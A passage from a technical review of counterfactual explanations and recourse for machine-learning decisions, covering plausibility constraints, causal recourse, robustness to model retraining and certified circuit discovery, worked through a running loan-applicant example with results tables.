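Suppose the highest acceptable score is 0.55. The solver can't represent the exponential directly, but a score of at most 0.55 is equivalent to an average path length of at least 8.8, which it can represent.

Khouna and colleagues set the share of outliers at 10 per cent, then checked how many certified minima passed the test when the solver ignored plausibility. The table gives the results for two exact methods, CPCF and OCEAN, on soft-voting forests.

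| Dataset | Numerical features | Plausible, CPCF | Plausible, OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 96% | 96% |
| Students | 0 | 90% | 88% |
| COMPAS | 0 | 82% | 84% |
| Online News | 37 | 82% | 82% |
| Phishing | 0 | 80% | 78% |
| Credit | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| German Credit | 1 | 68% | 72% |
| Spambase | 57 | 50% | 50% |
| Breast Cancer | 0 | 22% | 26% |
| Seeds | 7 | 18% | 18% |

With the constraint, every counterfactual was plausible on all ten datasets. That had to happen, because the solver can't return anything else.

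The figures without the constraint are more informative. They should be compared with 90 per cent, not 100, because the test flags a tenth of the real training examples. Certified minima on Adult and Students score about as well as real examples. On Seeds, 82 per cent of them look stranger than nine in ten real examples of the class they are meant to belong to. The critics are therefore right about some tabular datasets as well as about images, but the number of numerical features doesn't predict which ones. Online News has 37 and scores well, while Breast Cancer has none and scores badly.

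Both methods return exact minima, but their results sometimes differ. Ties would explain this, since only some of the tied counterfactuals may be plausible. The differences all occur on datasets with at most one numerical feature. The other features take a limited number of values, so ties should be common. A solver that listed all the tied minima could sometimes return a plausible one at no extra distance.

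### What the choice of outlier model decides

The certificate now also depends on the outlier model. Under the original loan rule with L1 distance, the applicant has income 3 and savings 2, and her minimum change is to raise her income by 1. Suppose an outlier model accepts only inputs with savings of at least 3, because approved customers rarely have less. Her nearest plausible counterfactual is then to raise her income by 0.5 and her savings by 1, at a distance of 1.5. If a stricter model requires savings of at least 4, she must raise her savings by 2, at a distance of 2.

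The minima of 1, 1.5 and 2 are all correct, and the bank's model is the same throughout. A bank that wanted to discourage applicants could choose the strictest outlier model and truthfully say that no smaller plausible change would work. Even the 10 per cent setting is a strong choice, since it treats a tenth of the real approved customers as implausible. If the applicant's nearest counterfactual exactly matched one of those customers, the solver would reject it.

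It's also unclear how many adversarial examples a plausibility constraint keeps out, because researchers disagree about where they come from. Among the theories Freiesleben reviews, Szegedy and colleagues placed them in regions of low probability, and Tanay and Griffin placed them slightly outside the real data. If either theory is right, a good outlier model should exclude most of them. But Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the right label in the training data but that people don't use, and a realistic input could contain such a pattern. Freiesleben bases his own account on the ideas of Szegedy and of Tanay and Griffin, but he thinks the dangerous cases are realistic inputs that the model hasn't seen. He also agrees with Ilyas and colleagues that models haven't really learned the robust concepts people use to tell objects apart. Woods and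 colleagues describe work by Stutz and colleagues, who created adversarial examples that conform to the distribution of the original data.

The experiments by Khouna and colleagues can't settle this because they test whether a counterfactual resembles the training data, not whether its new label is correct. The applicant with two extra pets, for example, would probably pass any outlier test.

FACE, a 2020 method by Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, builds plausibility into its measure of distance. It treats past cases as points and links the ones that are close together. Each link has a weight, which is higher if the link is long or crosses a region with little data. FACE then finds the route with the lowest total weight from the applicant to a past case that got the desired decision and lies in a well-populated region.

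Suppose an approved customer has income 4 and savings 2, but hardly any customers fall between that customer and the loan applicant, so the link of length 1 between them has a weight of 3. Many customers have income 3 and savings of 2, 3 or 4, so each link of length 1 along that route has a weight of only 1. FACE would recommend raising savings by 2, for a total weight of 2, although the income route is half as long.

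The algorithm that finds the shortest route is exact, so FACE's answer is also a provable minimum, though only among recorded cases and only for this measure of length. Unlike an isolation forest constraint, FACE takes into account the points along the way as well as the destination, which may matter to someone who has to get there gradually. However, its guarantee is harder to put into words. An applicant who knows the units can understand "No plausible change is smaller than 1.5", but "No route is shorter than 2" would tell her little, because the length combines distance with an estimate of how common each kind of customer is.

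### What people learn from close counterfactuals

Few researchers have tested whether closeness or plausibility helps people more. Kuhl and colleagues cite a review in which only about one in three studies of counterfactual explanations tested them with users, often with too few participants or other weaknesses. Their own experiment compares the two properties directly.

In November 2021, 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk played a game called Alien Zoo. Players chose how much of five different plants to feed to a pack of aliens, and a good diet made the pack grow. Six times, after every two feeding decisions, the game showed each player a counterfactual, a diet that would have given a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw plausible ones, which had to come from the data used to train the model.

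The players had to discover a hidden rule. Growth increased with plant 2, but only if the amount of plant 4 was 1 or 2, or the amount of plant 5 was at least 4. Plants 1 and 3 made no difference.

Players who saw the closest counterfactuals benefited more than those who saw plausible ones. Kuhl and colleagues had expected the opposite, because plausible counterfactuals would show players what the data looked like. The two groups didn't differ in how they rated the experience afterwards, so asking people which explanations they find useful might not have revealed the difference.

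Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people find a counterfactual plausible when it resembles what happened, so the closest ones may have seemed more plausible to the players. Another, simpler reason may be that the training data contained at most a third of the possible diets, so the nearest suitable diet in the data would often have changed plants 1 or 3 as well. A player who saw those changes could easily conclude that the plants mattered, just as Freiesleben's applicant might conclude that gender did.

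This is good evidence that unnecessary changes make a model harder to understand. It's weaker evidence against plausibility constraints in general, because no diet in Alien Zoo is unrealistic. The researchers generated every combination of plants and then removed most of the data at random, so the constraint excluded diets as sensible as the ones it kept. On real data, a plausibility constraint is meant to exclude inputs that make no sense. The model was also a small decision tree with five features, and adversarial examples are much less of a concern there than in an image classifier.

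*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) also describes user tests as scarce and criticises them for starting from what the systems produce. It proposes instead collecting the counterfactuals that people come up with for misclassified digits and doodles, and comparing these with the output of algorithms. According to psychological research that Kuhl and colleagues review, people who imagine how things could have gone differently tend to change events that were recent, exceptional or under someone's control. The standard distances take none of this into account. L1, for example, counts a one-unit change the same whether or not the applicant could have controlled it.

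### When the minimum says too little

An explanation can also be too small to be informative. *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations* (Luss and Dhurandhar, 2021) gives an extreme example for sufficient explanations, which keep only as much of the input as the model needs to give the same answer. A text classifier had labelled a post about a relaxation device as being about cars. An existing method removed words one at a time while the label stayed the same, until none were left. The empty result was a correct minimal explanation, because the classifier also labels an empty document as being about cars.

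Luss and Dhurandhar propose a sequence of explanations instead. It starts with the whole input and shrinks in small steps, each using only what remained after the previous one, without changing the model's answer. In one example, a credit applicant in good standing had held her oldest account for 207 months. An existing method reported that she would stay in good standing if the account were only 1.1 months old. The sequence went through 192, 175, 171 and 166 months before dropping to 11, which gives her several realistic cases as well as an extreme one.

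They tested the idea on 37 people with quantitative backgrounds. Participants saw a handwritten digit, the different answers two networks had given for it, and an explanation of each network's answer, and had to say which network had given which answer. Each person answered 30 questions, ten for each type of explanation. Participants were right 58.9 per cent of the time with the sequences, 43.5 per cent with LIME and 41.1 per cent with single minimal explanations.

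The differences are statistically significant, but 58.9 per cent isn't far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants could also answer "cannot tell", which they did most often with LIME, so part of the gap may reflect how willing they were to guess. A sequence also contains more information than a single picture, so the study shows that more information helped, but not that the gradual steps were the reason.

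The same idea could work for counterfactuals, although this study doesn't test it. A solver could return the nearest counterfactual at several levels of plausibility, each with its own certificate. The loan applicant would see that an income rise of 1 is enough in principle, that a more typical profile requires a total change of 1.5, and that a very typical one requires 2. She could then judge how much realism matters, and the bank would have less freedom to choose an outlier model that suits it.

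### When several minima tie

Tied counterfactuals can give different reasons for the same decision. Freiesleben calls this the Rashomon effect and considers how to deal with it an open question. Showing only one counterfactual hides the others, but showing several requires deciding how many and which ones.

Lim and colleagues choose one by a rule they illustrate with a table of eight people, modelled on the COMPAS dataset of criminal defendants. One of the eight is a white man under 25 with a minor offence, whom the system rates as medium risk. Two people rated low risk each differ from him in only two features. One is a black woman under 25, and the other is a white woman over 45.

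Lim and colleagues break the tie by counting how many people each candidate could serve as a counterfactual for within the same distance. The younger woman serves for three people and the older woman for two, so the method reports the younger one. The explanation he receives is that his rating would have been different if he had been female and black. The explanation leaves out age, although changing sex and age would have been just as small a change. An auditor looking for age discrimination would have needed the counterfactual with the older woman.

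The method also considers only recorded cases. This keeps its counterfactuals realistic, but the minimum can change whenever someone adds a case to the table, even if the model stays the same.

Exact ties should be rarer with continuous features, but near-ties cause the same problem. If one counterfactual lies at distance 1 and a completely different one at 1.01, an exact solver returns only the first. The bank could reverse their order by rescaling a feature by a few per cent, and it probably had no reason to prefer one scale to the other. Listing every counterfactual within, say, 10 per cent of the certified minimum would show the applicant both.

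## Whether the minimum still holds when a person acts on it

Suppose the loan applicant follows her certified explanation and tries to raise her income by 1. The proof covers one fixed model and assumes that income and savings can change separately. In the months this takes, her savings may also change, and the bank may retrain its model. The certified change could then be more than she needs, or too little to get her the loan.

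*Recourse* is what a person can do to obtain a different decision from a model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter et al., 2017), which proposed these explanations, points out that a counterfactual describes only what the model predicts, which may not match reality, so anyone can state one without knowing what causes what. But Wachter and colleagues also hope that explanations will help people act, and the result of an action depends on what causes what.

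### Editing an input and acting in the world

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe the difference with a *structural causal model*. (Karimi also led the work on MACE.) A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and a background term for everything else. Suppose the applicant saves half of any extra income, so that

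savings = 0.5 × income + u

where u covers other influences on her savings, such as an inheritance.

Editing an input means changing one number in her application and leaving the rest alone. *Intervening* on income means setting her income to a new value in the world and letting its effects follow. Karimi and colleagues predict those effects in three steps, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

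1. Work out the background term from her present record. With income 3 and savings 2, u is 0.5.
2. Set income to its new value, say 3.8.
3. Recompute everything that depends on income. Her savings become 0.5 × 3.8 + 0.5 = 2.4.

Her score is now 2 × 3.8 + 2.4 = 10, so the bank approves the loan. An income rise of 0.8 is enough, and the certified change of 1 is a quarter larger than she needs.

The certificate is still correct, because her income and savings have changed by 1.2 in total, which is more than the lower bound of 1. The certificate bounds the distance between two records, but she has to make only part of that change herself.

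The error can also go the other way. Suppose the better-paid job is in an expensive city, and each unit of extra income lowers her savings by 0.5. If she raises her income by 1, her savings fall to 1.5 and her score is only 9.5. She would need to raise her income by 1.333 instead. Karimi and colleagues give a similar example in which farmers move a rice paddy uphill to increase the yield. The new site is also colder, so the predicted yield may not improve.

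They prove that making a counterfactual's changes generally produces that counterfactual only if the changed features don't affect any others. Otherwise the person has to keep the affected features from changing. To reach exactly the certified counterfactual, with income 4 and savings 2, the applicant would have to spend the 0.5 she would normally have saved. In other cases, keeping a feature from changing may be difficult or impossible, and the distance doesn't include the effort of doing so.

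### The cheapest action

Karimi and colleagues therefore replace the search for the nearest input with a search for the cheapest action:

minimise cost(A) over all feasible actions A, subject to f(x_A) = y′ and x_A ∈ C

Here A sets one or more variables to new values, and x_A is the record that the three steps predict. If the causal model is right, a person who carries out the solution gets the decision she wants. If copying the changes from a nearest counterfactual is feasible and works, that action is by definition one of the candidates, so the solution never has a higher cost.

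The solvers from earlier sections can solve this problem, and Karimi and colleagues solved their examples by extending the MACE code. In the loan example, the proof hardly changes. A unit of income now adds 2.5 points, 2 directly and 0.5 through savings, while a unit of savings adds 1. Actions that total less than 0.8 therefore add less than the 2 points needed, so 0.8 is the certified minimum.

In the paper's example, a bank lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The nearest counterfactual adds $5,000 to the balance. But people save 30 per cent of their salary, so a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and together these meet the bank's threshold. When each change is divided by the range of its feature, the raise is about half the size of the $5,000 increase in balance.

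They also compared the two approaches on 50 people from the German Credit dataset. Copying the nearest counterfactual took 39 per cent more effort on average than the easiest action for a logistic regression model, and 65 per cent more for a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual was to wait six years. The easiest action was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which the causal model predicted would also shorten his repayment period by two months. These figures depend on how the measure of effort weighs years against dollars. They also depend on causal equations that the researchers fitted by linear regression, so nobody knows whether the easier actions would have worked for real applicants.

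A causal model also changes what it means for a feature to be off limits. A person can't act directly on her credit score, but it may rise when she pays off a debt. A solver that fixes the score at its current value rules out the records that her actions would produce. For a feature that can't change at all, such as race, Karimi and colleagues also exclude actions on anything that causes it.

Some actions add to an existing cause, and others replace it. Suppose the applicant, who saves half of her extra income, earns 0.4 more and receives 1 unit of savings from her family. If she keeps saving at that rate, her savings reach 3.2 and her score is exactly 10. If the model treats the gift as fixing her savings at 3, it predicts a score of 9.8 and a refusal. Someone has to decide which kind each action is before the solver starts.

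### When nobody knows the equations

All of this requires the true structural equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if an action affects other features, no amount or kind of data can in general guarantee recourse without those equations.

Even a randomised experiment may not show whether a change would have worked for a particular person. Suppose a trial finds that half of the people who take a budgeting course end up with enough savings, and so do half of those who don't take it. The course might have no effect on anyone, or it might help everyone who would otherwise have saved too little and harm everyone who would otherwise have saved enough. The trial would give the same result in both cases. For an applicant who skipped the course and saved too little, taking it would have made no difference in the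 first case but would have led to enough savings in the second. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to see the same person both with and without the course.

The theorem does not rule out guarantees based on weaker knowledge. If we know only that the loan applicant's savings won't fall when her income rises, raising her income by 1 is sure to work, though it may be more than she needs. Karimi and colleagues mention bounds on causal effects as a direction for future work.

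They propose two probabilistic substitutes. Both require knowing which features affect which, and both assume that no hidden factor influences several of them.

The first assumes that each variable is an unknown function of its causes plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that assigns probabilities to functions, to average over all the functions that could explain the data. It then looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

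expected approval score − γ × standard deviation ≥ 0.5

where the model approves scores of 0.5 or more, and a larger γ means more caution. To apply the same idea to our loan, suppose the bank estimates that savings rise by 0.5 per unit of income, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With γ = 2, it counts on a rise of only 0.3 and recommends earning 2 ÷ 2.3 = 0.87 more, instead of 0.8.

The second substitute assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who match the applicant in every feature that the action can't affect. An action that works for these people on average may still fail for her.

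Karimi and colleagues tested both on simulated loan applicants with seven variables. They had written the equations themselves, so they could check whether each action worked. For three types of model, the table gives the share of actions that worked and their average size, as a percentage of the features' ranges.

| Causal knowledge | Linear: worked | Linear: cost | Neural network: worked | Neural network: cost | Random forest: worked | Random forest: cost |
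|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 11.0 | 100% | 15.2 |
| Fitted linear equations | 19% | 15.4 | 80% | 11.0 | 94% | 15.6 |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 11.7 | 100% | 16.3 |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 23.7 | 95% | 12.0 | 100% | 17.9 |

On the linear model, four in five of the actions based on fitted equations failed, though they were almost as large as the correct ones. Any minimal action carries this risk because it stops right at the decision boundary, so a slight overestimate of its effects leaves the person just short. The Gaussian process avoided this with actions that were 14 per cent larger. Averaging over similar people made the actions 50 per cent larger, and 6 per cent of them still failed.

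The recommended changes worked more often for the forest, probably because the search tried only ten values per feature and so tended to overshoot the decision boundary. The researchers used gradient search for the other two models, which doesn't prove that the changes it found were the smallest possible. The simulation also gave every method a correct list of the causal links between features, which a real bank might not have.

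*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) builds probability into the definition of minimality. A factor such as "income rises by 0.8" is minimal if it produces the outcome with at least a chosen probability and no factor that the user prefers to it reaches that probability. The user supplies the order of preference, so the definition needs no distance measure. If the probabilities are estimated from samples, though, a statistical test replaces a proof of minimality.

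### The causes of a single decision

*Actual causation* concerns which facts caused a particular outcome, such as the rejection of one applicant. Under Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, a cause must meet three conditions. First, the cause and the outcome must both have occurred. Second, changing the cause must change the outcome under suitable settings of the other variables. Third, no smaller part of the cause can meet the first two conditions, which is the same idea as subset-minimality.

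*Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) applies a related measure, *responsibility*, to classifiers. Hana Chockler and Halpern defined the responsibility of a cause as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before changing the cause makes a difference. For example, the bank approves anyone who has either a guarantor or both a permanent job and collateral. If an applicant has none of the three, the missing guarantor has a responsibility of 1. The missing job and the missing collateral each have a responsibility of 1/2, because getting one matters only if she also gets the other.

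Bertossi shows that the features with the highest responsibility are exactly those that change in a counterfactual with the fewest changes. He finds them with *answer-set programs*, sets of logical rules for which a solver lists every solution. His programs can obey rules such as "age can't fall" and return all the smallest counterfactuals. An auditor worried about ties between these counterfactuals could also use the programs to check whether a feature changes in every one.

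Bertossi intervenes on the classifier's inputs, not on the applicant's circumstances. In effect, his causal model has an arrow from each feature to the decision and none between features. That model is right for explaining why the bank's program refused her, but it may be wrong for deciding what she should do. Suppose a permanent job would allow her to buy a car that counts as collateral. Getting the job would then be enough, so she wouldn't need to treat collateral as a separate step, even though the set {job, collateral} is still subset-minimal for the classifier.

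### Choosing experiments to test causal models

If observation can't settle which equations are right, experiments might. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, published a method for choosing them in September. It begins with a set of causal models that all fit the observed data:

1. Find the cheapest intervention for which two of the remaining models predict different results.
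2. Carry it out on the real system and discard every model that predicted the wrong result.
3. Repeat until no intervention within a chosen cost limit separates any two of the remaining models.

Suppose three models of the loan applicant all fit her present record. For each unit of extra income, one predicts that her savings will rise by 0.5, one that they will stay the same, and one that they will fall by 0.5. A small trial increase in her income would distinguish between the models, because each predicts a different change in her savings.

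When the method stops, all the remaining models predict the same outcome for every permitted intervention within the cost limit. If the true model was among the original candidates, these predictions are correct, so the method doesn't have to identify which model is true. The guarantee covers only interventions within the limit. Two models that predict the same outcomes for income rises of up to 1 may predict different ones for a rise of 2.

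Finding these interventions can be hard. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether a separating intervention exists within a given cost is NP-complete, even if every variable is yes-or-no and has at most two direct causes. The problem becomes manageable if each intervention can change only a few variables.

The researchers tested the method on networks that classify coloured handwritten digits. In the training images, ink colour was correlated with digit size. Ordinary networks made no errors on new images of this kind, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels 26 per cent of the time. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to. When none of the candidate models matched how a network worked, some certificates were wrong with no sign of a problem. Twenty further random interventions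 exposed 69 per cent of these wrong certificates.

This is compatible with the finding that no amount of data can guarantee recourse, because Khanzadeh and colleagues can run many experiments on the same image under identical conditions, while a bank can't rerun an applicant's year with everything else unchanged. They also distinguish their aim from recourse, since they look for the minimal intervention that exposes a disagreement between models rather than one that changes a decision. Their method is therefore more useful for studying a network than for helping people change its decisions about them.

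### Assumptions behind the advice

Even with the right causal equations, a change in a feature is not the same as an action. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) uses the example of a lender that looks at income and length of employment. To illustrate with numbers, suppose the lender approves anyone whose income, in units of €10,000, plus years in their current job is at least 8. An applicant has an income of 4 and has been in her job for 2 years, so she is 2 points short. The lender tells her that an income of 6 would have been enough.

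She finds a new job that pays 6. Her years in the job drop to 0, so her score is still 6 and the lender refuses her again. If she had stayed another year and received a raise of 1, she would have scored 5 + 3 = 8 and got the loan. The certificate was correct, but only for an applicant whose length of employment stayed at 2 years, and the explanation never mentioned length of employment.

Any explanation that lists only the features to change is shorter and easier to understand, but it doesn't tell the person which features she must not change. She may have good reasons to change some of them. Barocas and colleagues mention someone who is considering a job with better health insurance. Advising her to stay in her current job to get a loan could be bad advice overall, even if it involves the smallest change that would get her the loan.

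The burden of a change also differs from person to person. Scaling features by how much they vary in the training data doesn't measure how hard it would be for a particular applicant to get a raise or stay another year in her job. The lender could tailor its advice if it knew about her health, family and plans, but collecting this information would invade her privacy. And if the lender decides for her which changes to recommend, it can do so in its own interest.

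People also can't always stop at exactly the recommended value. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have spent five or more. A certificate of minimality covers only inputs closer to the applicant than the counterfactual, so it doesn't guarantee that she will still be accepted if she overshoots.

### When the bank changes its model

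Lenders routinely retrain their models, and a nearest counterfactual leaves no margin for this. Suppose the applicant's savings don't depend on her income, and the bank raises its threshold from 10 to 10.2 while she is working towards her loan. She raises her income by 1, as the bank advised, and her score reaches 10. This is below the new threshold, so the bank refuses her again.

According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. An applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the model had since changed. The applicant could then rely on the certified minimum, and the bank would bear the risk. But a promise wouldn't help the woman who changed jobs unless it also specified what had to stay the same.

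The alternative is to recommend a change that would still work after the model has changed. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (Jiang, Lan and colleagues, 2023) builds on an earlier definition, under which a counterfactual is *robust* if it stays valid for every model whose weights each differ from the present ones by at most δ.

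To check this, one replaces each weight w with the interval from w − δ to w + δ and works out the range of possible outputs. If even the lowest output is on the approved side, the counterfactual is robust. In the loan example, with δ = 0.1, the weight on income could fall from 2 to 1.9, the weight on savings from 1 to 0.9, and the threshold could rise from 10 to 10.1. With income 4 and savings 2, the applicant's lowest score is 1.9 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.4, which is below the threshold, so the nearest counterfactual isn't robust. For a network with ReLUs, an integer program can do this calculation.

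Jiang and colleagues' method, PROPLACE, finds robust counterfactuals by alternating between two integer programs:

1. Find the nearest counterfactual that is valid for every model on a list. At first, the list contains only the present model.
2. Among all the models within δ, find the one that gives this counterfactual the lowest score.
3. If that model still approves it, stop. Otherwise, add the model to the list and return to step 1.

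For the loan, the first round recommends an income rise of 1. The worst model gives this a score of 9.4, and the search adds that model to the list. The second round recommends a rise of 1.37, which even the worst model approves, so the search stops. The list contains only some of the possible models, so the distance in each round is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest robust counterfactual. The last round's counterfactual is also robust, so it must be the nearest robust one.

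PROPLACE adds a plausibility constraint by searching only among mixtures of the applicant's record and nearby robust training examples. Its minimum is therefore a minimum within that region, and the guarantee requires at least one robust training example.

### How often plain counterfactuals fail, and what robustness costs

Jiang and colleagues tested PROPLACE on neural networks with two hidden layers, explaining 50 decisions from each of four datasets. They then retrained each network 20 times, half the time with much more data and half with 1 per cent of the original data left out. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid and their average L1 distance. The plain counterfactuals come from Wachter's method. MILP-R is an earlier method that adds a robustness test to the solver-based search of Mohammadi and colleagues.

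| Dataset | Plain: still valid | Plain: distance | MILP-R: still valid | MILP-R: distance | PROPLACE: still valid | PROPLACE: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 89% | 0.175 | 100% | 0.024 | 100% | 0.046 |
| COMPAS | 57% | 0.170 | 100% | 0.040 | 100% | 0.039 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 84% | 0.148 | 100% | 0.059 | 100% | 0.058 |
| HELOC | 49% | 0.045 | 100% | 0.044 | 100% | 0.057 |

Plain counterfactuals failed in 11 to 51 per cent of cases. Certified minima might fail more often because they lie on the decision boundary, but this experiment didn't include any.

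For the same reason, the table doesn't show how much distance robustness adds. On three of the four datasets, the robust counterfactuals are closer than the plain ones, which would be impossible if the plain ones were true minima. The plain ones come from Wachter's method, a heuristic, which here went much further than necessary. The extra distance didn't protect people from retraining, because a counterfactual can be far from the applicant and still be close to the boundary. To measure the distance robustness adds, one would have to compare certified minima for the same people with and without the robustness constraint. In the loan example, with δ = 0.1, robustness increases the minimum distance by 37 per cent.

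The table gives some idea of how much distance plausibility adds. On Adult, PROPLACE's counterfactuals are almost twice as far away as those of MILP-R, which doesn't require them to resemble the training data.

The method does not guarantee the perfect results after retraining, because its proof covers only weights that move by at most δ, and retraining from a new random start can move them much further. A counterfactual can also stay valid after retraining without being provably robust. On COMPAS, 57 per cent of the plain counterfactuals did so, though none passed the robustness test. The test may therefore require counterfactuals to be further from the original input than ordinary retraining makes necessary, and the right value of δ is hard to know in advance.

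A probabilistic guarantee can be less demanding, and Hamman and colleagues published one for neural networks in 2023. According to Jiang and colleagues, Hamman's approach adapts an earlier test by Dutta and colleagues, which is based on the model's confidence about inputs around the counterfactual. Both groups chose their counterfactuals from training examples that pass their test, and these tended to be far from the applicant.

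*Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) instead considers random changes to the weights. If a tenth of the permitted changes made a counterfactual invalid, there would be less than a 1 per cent chance that 44 random changes would all leave it valid. The method uses this kind of reasoning to find how far the weights can move while at least a chosen share of the changes leave the counterfactual valid. In a small example with a target of 90 per cent, the limit was 0.115 per weight, and an exact check confirmed that the counterfactual stayed valid for about 92 per cent of the permitted changes. That doesn't give the applicant a 92 per cent chance of approval after retraining, because a bank doesn't change its weights at random.

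A robust recommendation should require a smaller income rise if the bank can predict how its model will change. If the bank knew that only the threshold would move, and only to 10.2, it could recommend a rise of 1.1 instead of 1.37. Research on using such predictions continues. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating recourse methods, cites an April 2026 version of a paper by Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari on "learning-augmented" robust recourse, which uses a prediction that may be wrong.

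*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) suggests that intervals could also help people who can't hit a target exactly. The model's weights would stay fixed, and intervals would replace the counterfactual's feature values. For example, if the loan applicant's income might end up 0.05 below her goal, the bank could recommend a rise of 1.05.

The same paper leaves the combination of robustness and causal effects to future work, but the calculation is simple for the loan. If the weights and the threshold can each move by 0.1, and the applicant saves half of her extra income, she needs an income rise of 1.11. If the new job instead lowers her savings by half of the extra income, she needs a rise of 1.79, so the certified minimum of 1 is too small in both cases.

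## Minimal interventions on the components inside a network

The changes discussed so far are all to a model's input. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who try to work out what the parts of a neural network do, instead change components inside the network. A *circuit* is a part of the network that supposedly accounts for a behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) describes the hypothesis behind the search for circuits, which is that networks' abilities may come from small circuits.

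To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the network's output stays the same. *Ablation* replaces a component's output with a fixed value, such as zero or its average. *Patching* replaces it with the value it would have on another input, although many researchers call both methods patching. A circuit is *faithful* if the output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network's output.

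The bank's rule with a bonus for savings computes the score as 2 × income + savings + 3 × the output of a bonus unit. That output is the amount by which savings exceed 3, or 0 if they don't. The applicant has savings of 2, so the bonus unit already outputs 0, and ablating it to zero leaves her score unchanged. The circuit without the bonus unit is therefore faithful for her.

A circuit is like a sufficient set of features, because keeping it preserves the output. The equivalent of a contrastive set is a *blocking set*, components whose removal makes the rest of the network unfaithful. Finding a minimal intervention inside a network means finding the smallest blocking set.

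### Certifying a circuit over a region

The bonus unit matters for other applicants, such as one with savings of 3.5, for whom it outputs 0.5 and the full network's score is therefore 1.5 points higher than the circuit's. Most methods for finding circuits check only a sample of inputs and can miss such cases. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (February 2026), Hadad, Katz and Bassan used a verifier to check every input in a region.

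The check compares the full network with a copy of it on the same input. In the copy, every component outside the circuit is fixed, for example at zero. The verifier then searches the region for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. If it proves there is none, the circuit is *input-robust*. With a tolerance of 1 point, the loan circuit passes if the applicant's savings can rise by at most 1.33 within the region, and fails if they can rise further.

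The test for a *patching-robust* circuit instead runs the circuit on the original input, while the components outside it take any values they could have on inputs in the region. The verifier runs one network on an input from the region and copies the outside components' values into a second network, which runs on the original input. If savings in the region go up to 3.5, the bonus unit can add up to 1.5 points to the applicant's score, even though her own savings are still 2.

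Hadad and colleagues tested both guarantees on four small image networks, using the verifier α,β-CROWN with a limit of 45 seconds for most queries. They used greedy deletion, removing a component whenever the rest stayed faithful. For comparison, they ran the same procedure but checked faithfulness only on three sample images. The table gives averages for input-robustness. The components are single neurons in the digit network. In the other networks, they are convolutional filters, each of which responds to one pattern across the image.

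| Network | Components | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuit: faithful across region | Certified circuit: size | Certified circuit: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 991 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 2,971 seconds |
| Runway images | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 180 seconds |

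The certified circuits are all faithful across the region because the method removes a component only after proving that the circuit stays faithful without it. The more useful result is that the sampled circuits, which took less than half a second to find, often fail. Adding one to three components was usually enough to guarantee faithfulness across the region. For one photograph of a bird, the certified circuit had an extra filter in the first layer, the only one in that layer's circuit that responded positively to the part of the image with most of the disturbance. That fits the idea that the extra components make the circuit more stable, but it's only one example.

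These regions are very small. In the digit images, each pixel could change by 1 per cent of the brightness range. At 5 per cent, none of the sampled circuits passed, and the certified ones explain little because they include 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average.

Circuit size also depends on the definition of "faithful", so "the smallest circuit", like "the smallest change", is meaningful only once the criterion is stated. For the three classifiers in the table, only the correct class's score had to stay within the tolerance, so a certified circuit could still give a different answer if another class's score rose. On the digit network, circuits averaged 12.0 neurons when the correct class had to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, and 28.1 when every class's score had to stay within 4 points.

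Patching-robustness took longer to certify for the larger networks. Certifying a CIFAR-10 circuit took 90 minutes on average, and the circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters. On the digit network, the certified circuits averaged 17.0 neurons, slightly fewer than those found with zero ablation. Patching can require fewer neurons because a small region keeps the patched values close to the original ones. If the region contained only the original input, patching would change nothing and even an empty circuit would pass. In a later experiment that required both guarantees, one search returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded.

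### Four grades of minimality

A faithful circuit can still contain components it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network that has two yes-or-no inputs and six components:

- Component 1 copies the second input.
- Components 2 and 3 both copy the first input.
- Components 4 and 5 both output 1 if the two inputs differ, and 0 otherwise.
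- Component 6 always outputs 0.

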